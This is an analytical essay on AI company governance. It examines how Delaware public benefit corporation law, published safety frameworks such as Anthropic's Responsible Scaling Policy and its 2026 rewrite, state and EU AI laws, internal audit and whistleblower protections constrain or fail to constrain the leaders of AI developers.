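Directors of an ordinary Delaware company should be able to explain a decision as good for stockholders, at least in the long run. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can defend more decisions, because they can also justify one as good for the people it affects or for the public benefit in the charter.

Suppose a release would change stockholders' wealth by *s*, the welfare of the people it affects by *a*, and progress toward the public benefit by *b*, compared with waiting. A board that weighs these effects calculates something like

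*w*₁*s* + *w*₂*a* + *w*₃*b*

and releases the model if the total is positive. The law does not fix the weights. If *s* = 10, *a* = −8 and *b* = 1, equal weights give a total of 3 and favor release. Doubling the weight on the people affected gives −5 and favors waiting. Two boards could look at the same forecasts, reach opposite decisions and both comply with the law.

The values of *a* and *b* are also guesses. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Cornell professor Sarah Kreps said people in Silicon Valley "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity". A leader who has drifted without noticing would sincerely give *b* a high value. McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn of a less innocent case, in which benefit corporations can treat the public "as a mere pretext" for profit.

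The charter probably gives directors little extra discretion over releases. As Weiss points out, directors of ordinary companies can already justify either speed or caution as good for long-term value, and courts rarely second-guess them if they are informed and have no conflict of interest. The charter matters more when a company is for sale, because directors of an ordinary company who sell control must normally seek the best price reasonably available. This rule is called the *Revlon* duty, after a 1986 case.

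In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Nathan Cook, ruled that this duty does not apply to PBCs. The case, *Drakes Landing*, concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. MPower was running short of cash, and two lenders that already owned about a quarter of its stock offered to rescue it in exchange for the right to convert their loans into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round. Converting would raise their stake to about 85%. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal, and other stockholders sued because they thought the committee had not looked hard enough for a better one.

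The judge dismissed the case under the safe harbor. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the stockholders had complained only about the search for a better price. They never alleged that the committee had failed to inform itself about the company's mission or the other people affected. The ruling suggests that stockholders will find it hard to win a case against a PBC's directors by showing only that the directors cost them money.

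*Drakes Landing* should not be applied to a leader with a personal interest in the outcome, because the stockholders accepted that the committee was independent, and directors chosen by one of the lenders had stayed out of the board's vote. The judge also left open whether courts should review sales of PBCs more strictly than other decisions. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) quotes the judge as calling the standard of conduct for PBC directors only "slightly different" from the usual one.

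### Protection for leaders who refuse

The same discretion protects a leader who turns down money to avoid doing harm. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that Twitter's directors could not have rejected Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022 just because they didn't trust him to run a public forum. Directors of a PBC could have considered that. If a careless rival offered a large premium for Anthropic, the directors could lawfully refuse because of what the rival might do with Anthropic's models.

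Weiss thinks founders exaggerate their need for the charter's protection, because investors in start-ups almost never sue over product decisions. Venture capitalists who sue founders find it harder to invest in the next promising company. This deterrent is weaker after a stock market listing, when anyone can buy shares and many investors have no reputation with founders to protect. The charter is probably more useful to a cautious leader at Anthropic today than it was before November 2026.

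Ordinary law on conflicts of interest still applies, because the safe harbor covers only disinterested decisions. A director who voted to buy computing power from a company they secretly owned could not defend the vote by citing humanity's long-term benefit. This limits leaders' drift toward enriching themselves, at least when the leader gains something that other stockholders do not.

But the law on conflicts does much less to restrain drift toward status or control. Suppose a chief executive rejects a takeover that would be good for both stockholders and safety because they cannot bear to work for someone else. A court might notice that their job was at stake. It would have more trouble identifying a conflict if a chief executive rushed out a model to be remembered as the person who built AGI, because that reward would not appear in any contract or bank account.

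### A risky release in humanity's name

Suppose a developer's safety team finds that a new model is unusually good at breaking into computer systems and asks for two more months to test safeguards. The board releases the model immediately. According to the minutes, the directors thought defenders would benefit from early access and that a less careful rival was about to release something similar.

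A stockholder with enough shares could sue, but would have to get past each part of the safe harbor:

| Question | What would help the stockholder | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Was the director informed? | The director never saw the safety team's findings | The director read them and disagreed |
| Was the director disinterested? | The director also ran a company that needed the model released | The director owned a lot of the developer's stock |
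| Could a sensible person have approved? | The release served no plausible purpose | The release was a bad bet |

The last test is very hard for a stockholder to meet. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the judge in *Drakes Landing* interpreted the test as a ban on corporate waste. Weiss describes a wasteful decision as utterly irrational, not just unwise. Simmerman and colleagues work at Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advised Anthropic on its listing, but their reading agrees with Cooley's.

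The stockholder's best chance is therefore to show that the directors did not know what they were approving. This makes the directors somewhat accountable for their process, because it gives them a reason to read the test results and ask questions. It also gives them a reason to build a written record that will help defend the decision. Cooley advises PBC boards to record how they weighed all three interests while they are deciding. Such a record helps a board that has already made up its mind as well as a careful one.

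Even a successful lawsuit would probably come too late. A court could order a company to stop offering a model through its website, but it couldn't retrieve a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

The safe harbor protects directors but does not mention executives. If the chief executive approved the release without consulting the board, a stockholder could challenge that decision under the rules that apply to officers of any company. The hospital still could not use those rules to enforce the charter.

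### A founder who wants to give up the status

Delaware once required a two-thirds vote to remove a company's public benefit duty, and stockholders who objected could have a court value their shares and make the company pay them that amount. In 2020 the state abolished both rules, which made it easier for a founder to remove the duty. The same change made it easier to become a public benefit corporation, which the software company Veeva did in 2021.

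A Delaware company can now normally give up public benefit status the way it makes most other charter amendments. The board proposes the change, and holders of a majority of the votes approve it. Under the old rule, a founder with Mark Zuckerberg's 60.8% of the votes would have needed support from holders of another 6%. Now that founder needs no other shareholder's vote, and nobody else has to agree if the founder also chooses the board.

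At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% would be enough to win the stockholders' vote unless the charter sets a higher bar. The board is a bigger obstacle because it must propose the change first. According to Ortutay, the trust elects three of the seven directors outright, and other stockholders elect three. The trust also nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The founders' three directors would need one more vote, and the seventh director is the most likely to provide it.

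Objecting stockholders could try to show that the founder had a conflict of interest. They would have a good case if the change cleared the way for a deal that paid the founder more than everyone else. Their case would be weaker if the change only raised the share price, because all stockholders would benefit in proportion to their holdings. The loss would then fall on the public, which cannot sue.

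Musk's company xAI is the main example of an AI developer giving up public benefit status. It was a Nevada company, so Delaware's rules did not apply. Press reports in August 2025 said xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The change took more than a year to become widely known, which shows that a company can give up the status with little public notice. There is no public explanation of why xAI did it, so the episode does not establish that anyone had drifted toward self-serving choices.

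A leader who has drifted toward self-serving choices may still prefer to keep the company's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC), because it rarely prevents a profitable release, helps directors reject unwelcome offers for the company, and sounds good to employees and regulators. A company still being a PBC after ten years is therefore weak evidence that its leaders haven't changed.

### What Anthropic tells investors

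Anthropic's prospectus discloses the balancing duty but does not commit the company to putting the mission ahead of investors' returns whenever the two conflict. The founders are allowed to slow down for safety but are not required to.

Anthropic also warns that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the company does not fully maximize profits, but is also "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety".

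These warnings protect leaders whether they favor profit or safety. Investors who knew that the company might give up profits, or that safety might fall behind, will find it hard to complain when either happens. The prospectus creates one risk for a dishonest leader, because misleading investors about how the company weighs safety against profit could be securities fraud. Leaders can avoid this risk by promising very little.

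Ortutay recalls that Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus. The motto was not legally binding, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it. Anthropic's commitment has more legal force because it is in its charter, but no Delaware court has yet had to decide whether a company neglected its public benefit. The dispute in *Drakes Landing* was over money, and Weiss knows of no reported Delaware lawsuit to enforce a PBC's social mission.

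### Reforms that would make the duty enforceable

One proposal is to require an outside assessment. Delaware doesn't require a PBC to publish its statement, report more often, or have an outsider certify its performance, but a PBC can commit itself to any of these in its charter or bylaws. An assessor whom the executives did not choose could at least check the company's testing records. The reports would have to come more often than every two years, since a developer may release several generations of models in that time.

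Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, calls for a second prospectus on the risks to everyone else. This would help outsiders compare a company's predictions with what happened. But an ordinary prospectus is fairly reliable because investors can sue over false statements, and a public version would need someone with a similar right to sue.

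Letting more people sue would address the biggest gap in the law, but extending that right to everyone "materially affected" by advanced AI would create new problems, because that includes nearly everybody. Rivals could sue to delay a competitor's product, and patients could sue because a cautious company had held back a model that might help find a cure. Most of these lawsuits would fail anyway if the safe harbor stayed the same. It would be better to give the right to a state attorney general, who already supervises charities, or to a body like the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If a court found that a decision was uninformed or conflicted, it could order disinterested directors to make it again instead of choosing the right balance itself.

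McDonnell and Rozenshtein discuss stronger forms of government involvement. Regulators could appoint one or a few directors, or observers who attend board meetings. The government could also require AI developers to hold a federal charter, which a regulator could revoke if a company behaved unsafely. A federal charter would solve the problem of easy exit, because a founder could not vote to leave it. But it would also give more power over AI companies to politicians, who can drift toward self-serving choices too.

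McDonnell and Rozenshtein also suggest lighter regulation for companies with better governance. PBC status alone should not qualify, because a company can adopt it without giving anyone outside the boardroom more power. They themselves see more promise in arrangements that change who chooses the directors. They cite research on companies owned by nonprofit foundations, which are common in Denmark. Most studies find that these companies do about as well financially as similar ordinary companies, and the more limited evidence on their social performance is also fairly positive.

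Companies could strengthen their charters without waiting for new laws. A developer's charter could treat a clear failure to balance the three interests as disloyalty, which would expose directors to damages. It could replace a vague public benefit with specific duties, such as completing certain tests before each release. It could also restore the two-thirds vote for giving up PBC status and exclude the founders' shares from the count. Like a sunset clause, these provisions would need protection from a founder who could otherwise delete them alone.

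## Published safety commitments and the power to change them

A public benefit charter is too vague to settle whether a company should release a particular model. Developers make more specific promises in their safety frameworks, but their leaders can often change these promises.

### The four parts of a commitment

A safety commitment has four parts:

1. a trigger, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon
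2. an action the company must take when a model reaches the trigger
3. a judge, who decides whether that has happened
4. a rule for amending the commitment

A strict promise can still leave a leader free if the leader judges when it applies or can change its text. Dario Amodei made such a promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Stopping is the strongest action a developer could promise, but the trigger is a change in the leaders' own beliefs, which self-serving drift would make less likely.

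The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, and the September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The Anthropic policy is version 3.4, from July, which the company still listed as current on December 2.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Models that could help make chemical or biological weapons, sabotage the institutions using them, or greatly speed up AI research | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | A "critical capability level" in areas such as weapons, hacking, manipulation or AI research |
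| Action | Keep at least the current safeguards and publish risk reports; delay only in certain situations that depend on rivals | Have sufficient safeguards before release and, at "Critical", during development | Review the argument that the model is safe before release and, for some research abilities, before wide internal use |
| Judge | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | The chief executive or a designee; the safety committee can overrule them | A governance body inside Google |
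| Amendment | Those two officers propose; the board approves after consulting the trust | An internal safety group recommends; the company's leaders decide, under the committee's oversight | Google revises it as its understanding develops |

Insiders make the first judgment at all three companies. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The first two people to hold the post, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, are co-founders whose fortunes depend on the company's success.

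Critics raised this problem before the 2026 rewrite. In a forum debate under *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one commenter objected that a chief executive has a huge incentive to release models. Another replied that the chief executive and the officer only accept or reject a report arguing that a model is below the threshold. This limits them, because somebody must first write a plausible report, but the people who write it work for the chief executive.

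### The pause that Anthropic gave up

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress got ahead of its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The commitment covered both development and release, according to the AI governance research organisation GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

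Later versions of Anthropic's policy were less strict than press accounts suggest. Under one of them, if a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic could first use temporary measures to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* instead describes a "binary trigger".

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole document. The new policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the entire industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The company sets goals in a public "roadmap", but these are "not hard commitments". It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

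A duty to delay survives in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning ones that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead.
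- **Competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Neither duty applies when Anthropic is level with a careless rival, which is when the temptation to hurry is greatest. In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but that freedom does not require a reckless leader to pause.

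Amending the policy requires the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees therefore had to be consulted on the February rewrite but could not block it, and they had not yet filled all four of their seats on the board. They have since gained some power over the policy, including the right, granted in April, to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. The trustees and the board must also both approve any risk report whose case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the danger its rivals already create. The trustees can therefore block a report that relies on an argument a drifting leader would find useful, but the executives who approve the report can influence whether it seems to rely heavily on that argument.

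### The company's reasons and its critics' replies

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Let *d* be the danger that a pause removes by holding back Anthropic's own models, and *c* the danger it adds by weakening a careful developer. The pause makes the world safer only if

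*d* > *c*

The argument is valid, but nobody can measure either quantity, and the people estimating them become richer if *c* is larger. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that he helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, partly to make companies work urgently on safeguards, and that he now thinks public goals do this better than rigid commitments. His early role makes him well informed, but he is not neutral, since he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

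Critics replied that other people had relied on the promise. A commenter on Karnofsky's LessWrong post recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and asks why any other developer should now make such a commitment. This complaint holds even if the new policy is wiser, because a company that drops a promise when it may become burdensome still benefits from the staff and goodwill the promise attracted, but avoids the burden of keeping it.

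The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a broader attack on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it, and says it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *AISN #86* reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include the economist Oliver Hart, who helped develop the idea of amoral drift, and both supporters and opponents of speeding AI up.

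*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, describing the danger as "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". His description closely matches self-serving drift that leaders do not notice. The signatures are evidence of how widely people distrust Anthropic, but not of why its leaders changed the policy. Some signers also have commercial interests in AI, and Hendrycks has advised xAI, a competitor.

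Anthropic announced the February rewrite and newspapers covered it, so "quietly" describes it poorly. The word better fits a change in May 2025, when Anthropic amended a footnote so that its next security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not much affect the risks in question. That may be right, but a standard does not restrain leaders much if they can lower it the week before they have to meet it.

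### Who decided that Anthropic had met its threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether a threshold in its own policy had been met. The threshold is for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, because such progress could soon outpace safety work. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" progress at double the usual rate, so that AI improves as much in one year as it otherwise would in two. If models normally become 9 times more powerful in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and better methods, at the doubled rate they would become 9², or 81, times more powerful. It must also be plausible that automated research explains much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

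*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company reached its decision. In an August report, Anthropic said that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated from the unpublished version that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not. On November 10, Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

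Anthropic had reworded this threshold on July 8, a week before the date METR considered. Under the new wording, steady or slowing progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. The change had a sensible purpose, which was to make the threshold detect runaway improvement, but the company was defining the threshold while it was close to reaching it.

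Anthropic declared the threshold met, which is some evidence that a company can judge itself honestly. But the declaration had few consequences for the company. The policy calls for ambitious security research, for logging all critical AI development and for searching the logs for suspicious behavior by staff or AI systems, but it does not require a pause. The policy in force before February also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, and it came with required safeguards. It is easier for a company to be honest about whether a model has crossed a threshold when it no longer has to stop work as a result.

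The finding may not lead to outside review. The policy requires such a review when a heavily redacted risk report covers "highly capable" models, and Anthropic says its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably isn't one. The company's finding that it has met the threshold is therefore based on its expectations, and it has not yet named a model that meets it. It has not published the forecasts it relied on, and METR could not disclose them. The trustees could ask for a review anyway, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that they had not used this power for the August report.

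### Lowering safeguards because a rival has

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to reduce its requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" abilities in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

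The announcement is the most useful condition, because it would prevent a drifting leader from using the exception secretly. The other conditions are weaker than they look. OpenAI only has to stay safer than the rival in question, so it could cut its own safeguards heavily if that rival had almost none. A more dangerous rival would also make OpenAI's own contribution to the danger seem smaller.

Suppose the rival's model creates a 2% chance of a catastrophic attack each year, and looser safeguards at OpenAI would add 0.1 percentage points. OpenAI might reasonably say this increase is not meaningful. But if ten developers made the same calculation, together they would raise the yearly risk from 2% to 3%. Anthropic requires its trustees' approval when it relies heavily on such comparisons, while OpenAI's leaders make the decision unless the safety committee overrules them.

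### Drift or an honest change of mind

Anthropic's rewrite looks more like mission drift caused by competition than self-serving drift, because rivals with different leaders had already adopted similar terms. OpenAI added its exception ten months before Anthropic dropped the pause, and Google DeepMind had also written that it might adopt some protections only if others did. But the leaders of all three companies gain money and status from faster releases, and that shared temptation could produce the same result.

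The timing of the rewrite fits both explanations. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while others moved ahead, had "not yet arisen", and changing a rule before it applies is better than changing it once a valuable model breaks it. However, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had said that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the old policy's first threshold for automated research, so its leaders could anticipate the constraint.

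A rival explanation is political pressure. On the same day, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, news broke that the US defense secretary was pressing the company for unrestricted military use of Claude. That news probably did not cause the rewrite. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that one of the roadmap's goals is dated February 19, and a policy of this length takes more than a few days to prepare. Earlier private pressure could still have contributed.

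If Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe that one company cannot safely pause alone, they should want laws that make every company pause. Anthropic's record on regulation is mixed. It endorsed California's safety law in 2025, and Amodei's November essay proposes legal limits on the pace of AI development. But the Center for AI Safety says the company lobbied to weaken safety bills, and a critical essay summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF* makes the same charge about an earlier California bill and New York's law. A company can object to a bill because it is badly written, so the amendments Anthropic requested would be the best evidence of its motives.

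Anthropic's leaders have also accepted some delays and limits that their policy did not clearly require. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recent progress had convinced him that developers must slow down. On November 30 he announced several delays. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that general releases are paused until the company is better at detecting misuse. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one model. It postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

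These delays are evidence against the idea that Amodei now simply wants to go faster. They also weaken the case for dropping the old commitment, since Anthropic evidently can slow down alone for a while. But Amodei said the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied" by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The same few people will judge whether they are satisfied, so a delay on these terms lasts only while they remain cautious.

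Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the public record whether the February rewrite was partly self-serving. They might be able to tell if they could see the trustees' advice, earlier drafts and the board's minutes. Anthropic could publish the trust's written opinion with every future amendment, which would give outsiders a view recorded at the time by people who own no shares.

### Whether companies have kept earlier promises

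In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. For protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that guarded its models well but disclosed nothing would also score zero, so the scores measure accountability more than conduct.

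At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promised to publish safety frameworks. They agreed to set the level at which risks become intolerable and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below it. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the 12 frameworks that followed against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

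Stelling and colleagues graded only the documents and did not assess the companies' behavior. But they found that companies generally did not say which capabilities would make them pause development, so most had not clearly kept the most important part of their Seoul promise. Anthropic's current policy is also hard to reconcile with that promise, because the company's duty to delay now depends on what its competitors do.

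Companies tend to review themselves more leniently. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic admitted to several lapses, including finishing some tests three days late and omitting basic techniques for finding out what a model can do. It judged that they posed minimal risk, extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lapses, but a company that extends a deadline after missing it will usually pass its next review.

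Softer goals can still lead companies to act. Anthropic promised to build an internal system that would find ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so. It reported success in October 2026, almost three months early, though it had both chosen the goal and judged the result itself.

### Laws that make promises enforceable

A company's safety commitment becomes an obligation when someone outside the company can penalise a breach. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for three laws that now make such commitments enforceable to some extent.

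| Law | Main duty | Status | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | In force since January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks from the most capable models | Duties began in August 2025 and fines became possible in August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

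A US executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an order cannot repeal them.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. The company can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Leaders therefore have to follow a commitment only until they remove it from the framework. The law may even encourage them to promise less. Anthropic says it meets the law's requirements through separate compliance documents, so a breach of its better-known policy is not necessarily a breach of the law.

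Vague wording also makes enforcement harder. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with "High" hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods. If a company can settle such a dispute by explaining what it meant, it still decides for itself when its safeguards are required.

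The penalties under the state laws are very small compared with Anthropic's revenue, which was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, or $1 million about every eight minutes. At that rate, a fine of 3% of a year's revenue under the EU law would be about $2 billion. The EU law is also harder to escape by rewriting a policy, because the law itself imposes the duty to reduce risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed a code of practice that requires them to give EU regulators an unredacted copy of each new version of their frameworks within five business days.

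Under consumer law, the US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads customers about something important to their choices, which could include its safety practices. A company would risk such action if it kept advertising a safeguard it had dropped, but would face much less legal risk if it announced the change.

Investors have stronger rights. A company that sells shares to the public is liable for important false statements in its registration statement, even if it did not mean to deceive. US law's special protection for companies' forecasts does not cover an initial public offering. Anthropic's filings became more candid as its listing approached. On October 26 it warned that it might not notice a major acceleration in its progress until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened. Eight days later it disclosed that it had met its threshold,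 and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. METR's published criticism may have contributed, and fear of lawsuits probably helped too.

None of these American rules stops a company from weakening its safety commitments and truthfully saying so. Legislators could require developers to give 90 days' public notice before loosening a commitment, and to keep the old version in force for any model already in training. A leader could still loosen the policy, but could not use the looser version to release the model that had made the change attractive.

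## How directors and outsiders learn what leaders are doing

Even a strict safety commitment fails if nobody who could enforce it learns that a leader has broken it. A veto also fails if its holders don't learn about the decisions they should block. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, and the directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust can help dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, but both groups get much of their information from the executives they oversee.

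Suppose one proposed model in ten is dangerous, and a committee blocks every model it knows to be dangerous. An honest chief executive reports every danger, while one who has drifted reports one in ten. If there is a 20% chance that the chief executive has drifted, the chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous is

(0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 2%

A committee could reasonably approve a model at those odds. But it would miss 90% of the dangerous models that a drifted leader proposed, and a stronger veto would not help. A second source of information that independently caught half of the dangerous models would cut the misses to 45%. That source could be internal auditors, other staff, outside evaluators or regulators, as long as the chief executive cannot silence it.

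### Internal auditors who report to the board

Jonas Schuett's *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) argues for internal auditors, employees who check whether a company's controls work and who report to the board instead of the chief executive. Schuett uses a standard model with three lines of responsibility. At an AI developer, the researchers who build and test models would manage the risks of their own work, and a safety team would advise and challenge them. Internal auditors would check whether both groups had done what they told the board.

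Schuett expects internal auditors to find practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and take reports from whistleblowers. He also warns that auditors slow work down, can come under senior managers' control, and miss problems they can't recognise. The last limit is serious at an AI developer, because few auditors can judge whether a test of a model's hacking ability was any good.

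A fraud at the telecoms company WorldCom shows why access to the board matters. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, found that managers had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary costs as investments. Her boss, the finance chief Scott Sullivan, asked her to delay the audit. She went to the head of the board's audit committee, and WorldCom soon fired Sullivan and disclosed the fraud, which its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed. One famous success is little evidence of how often internal auditors succeed, but Cooper would have found this much harder if Sullivan had controlled her only route to the directors.

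The European Union's code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, contains a version of Schuett's proposal. Signatories must make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board or another independent body that their risk management is adequate. But the code allows an "equivalent" to an internal audit function, so outsiders cannot tell from a signature whether a company employs auditors with the right skills. A board that wanted more protection from a drifting chief executive could appoint the head auditor itself and set the auditors' pay and budget.

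### OpenAI's exit agreements

Staff can tell directors things that no audit plan would cover. OpenAI's directors relied on staff in 2023, when Ilya Sutskever's memo drew mainly on screenshots from Mira Murati. But staff depend on the company for their pay, and often for most of their wealth.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed, and those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, though he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

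Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents with such provisions and his signature. Altman may have signed them without reading them closely, so they do not prove that he lied. Within days, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

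In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*. They asked companies to stop using such agreements and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. In July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from going to regulators. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged the same month that some of his company's severance agreements had also included non-disparagement terms, and said the company would not enforce them.

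The threat in OpenAI's terms to take former employees' shares could keep them quiet even if the company never took any. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of them had something important to say about its leaders.

### What the law and company policies protect

California's SB 53 now bars developers of the most capable models from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a serious danger. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees can report to California's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate.

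Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting process. They must give each person who files a report monthly updates and inform officers and directors every quarter, but they don't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. Directors can therefore hear about a chief executive's drift toward self-serving choices without the chief executive seeing the report first.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happened to see altered test results might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Neither law offers much protection to someone who tells a journalist that the chief executive is lawfully gathering too much power. Anthropic's employees gained another protection when the company went public, because federal law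 forbids listed companies to retaliate against staff who report suspected securities fraud. That law could protect an employee who believes the company has misled investors about its safety testing.

Companies have been slow to publish their reporting policies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers, found in mid-2025 that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI did so after the dispute over its exit agreements. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy let staff report breaches anonymously to the responsible scaling officer, and provided for telling the board if the complaint was about that officer. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, held the post at the time, so a complaint about another founder would have gone first to a close colleague of that person.

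Directors also cannot tell from a written policy why a company dismissed someone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, said he had been warned after sending directors a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. Directors could learn more from a yearly report of how many people complained, how many of them later left, and how many complaints reached the board.

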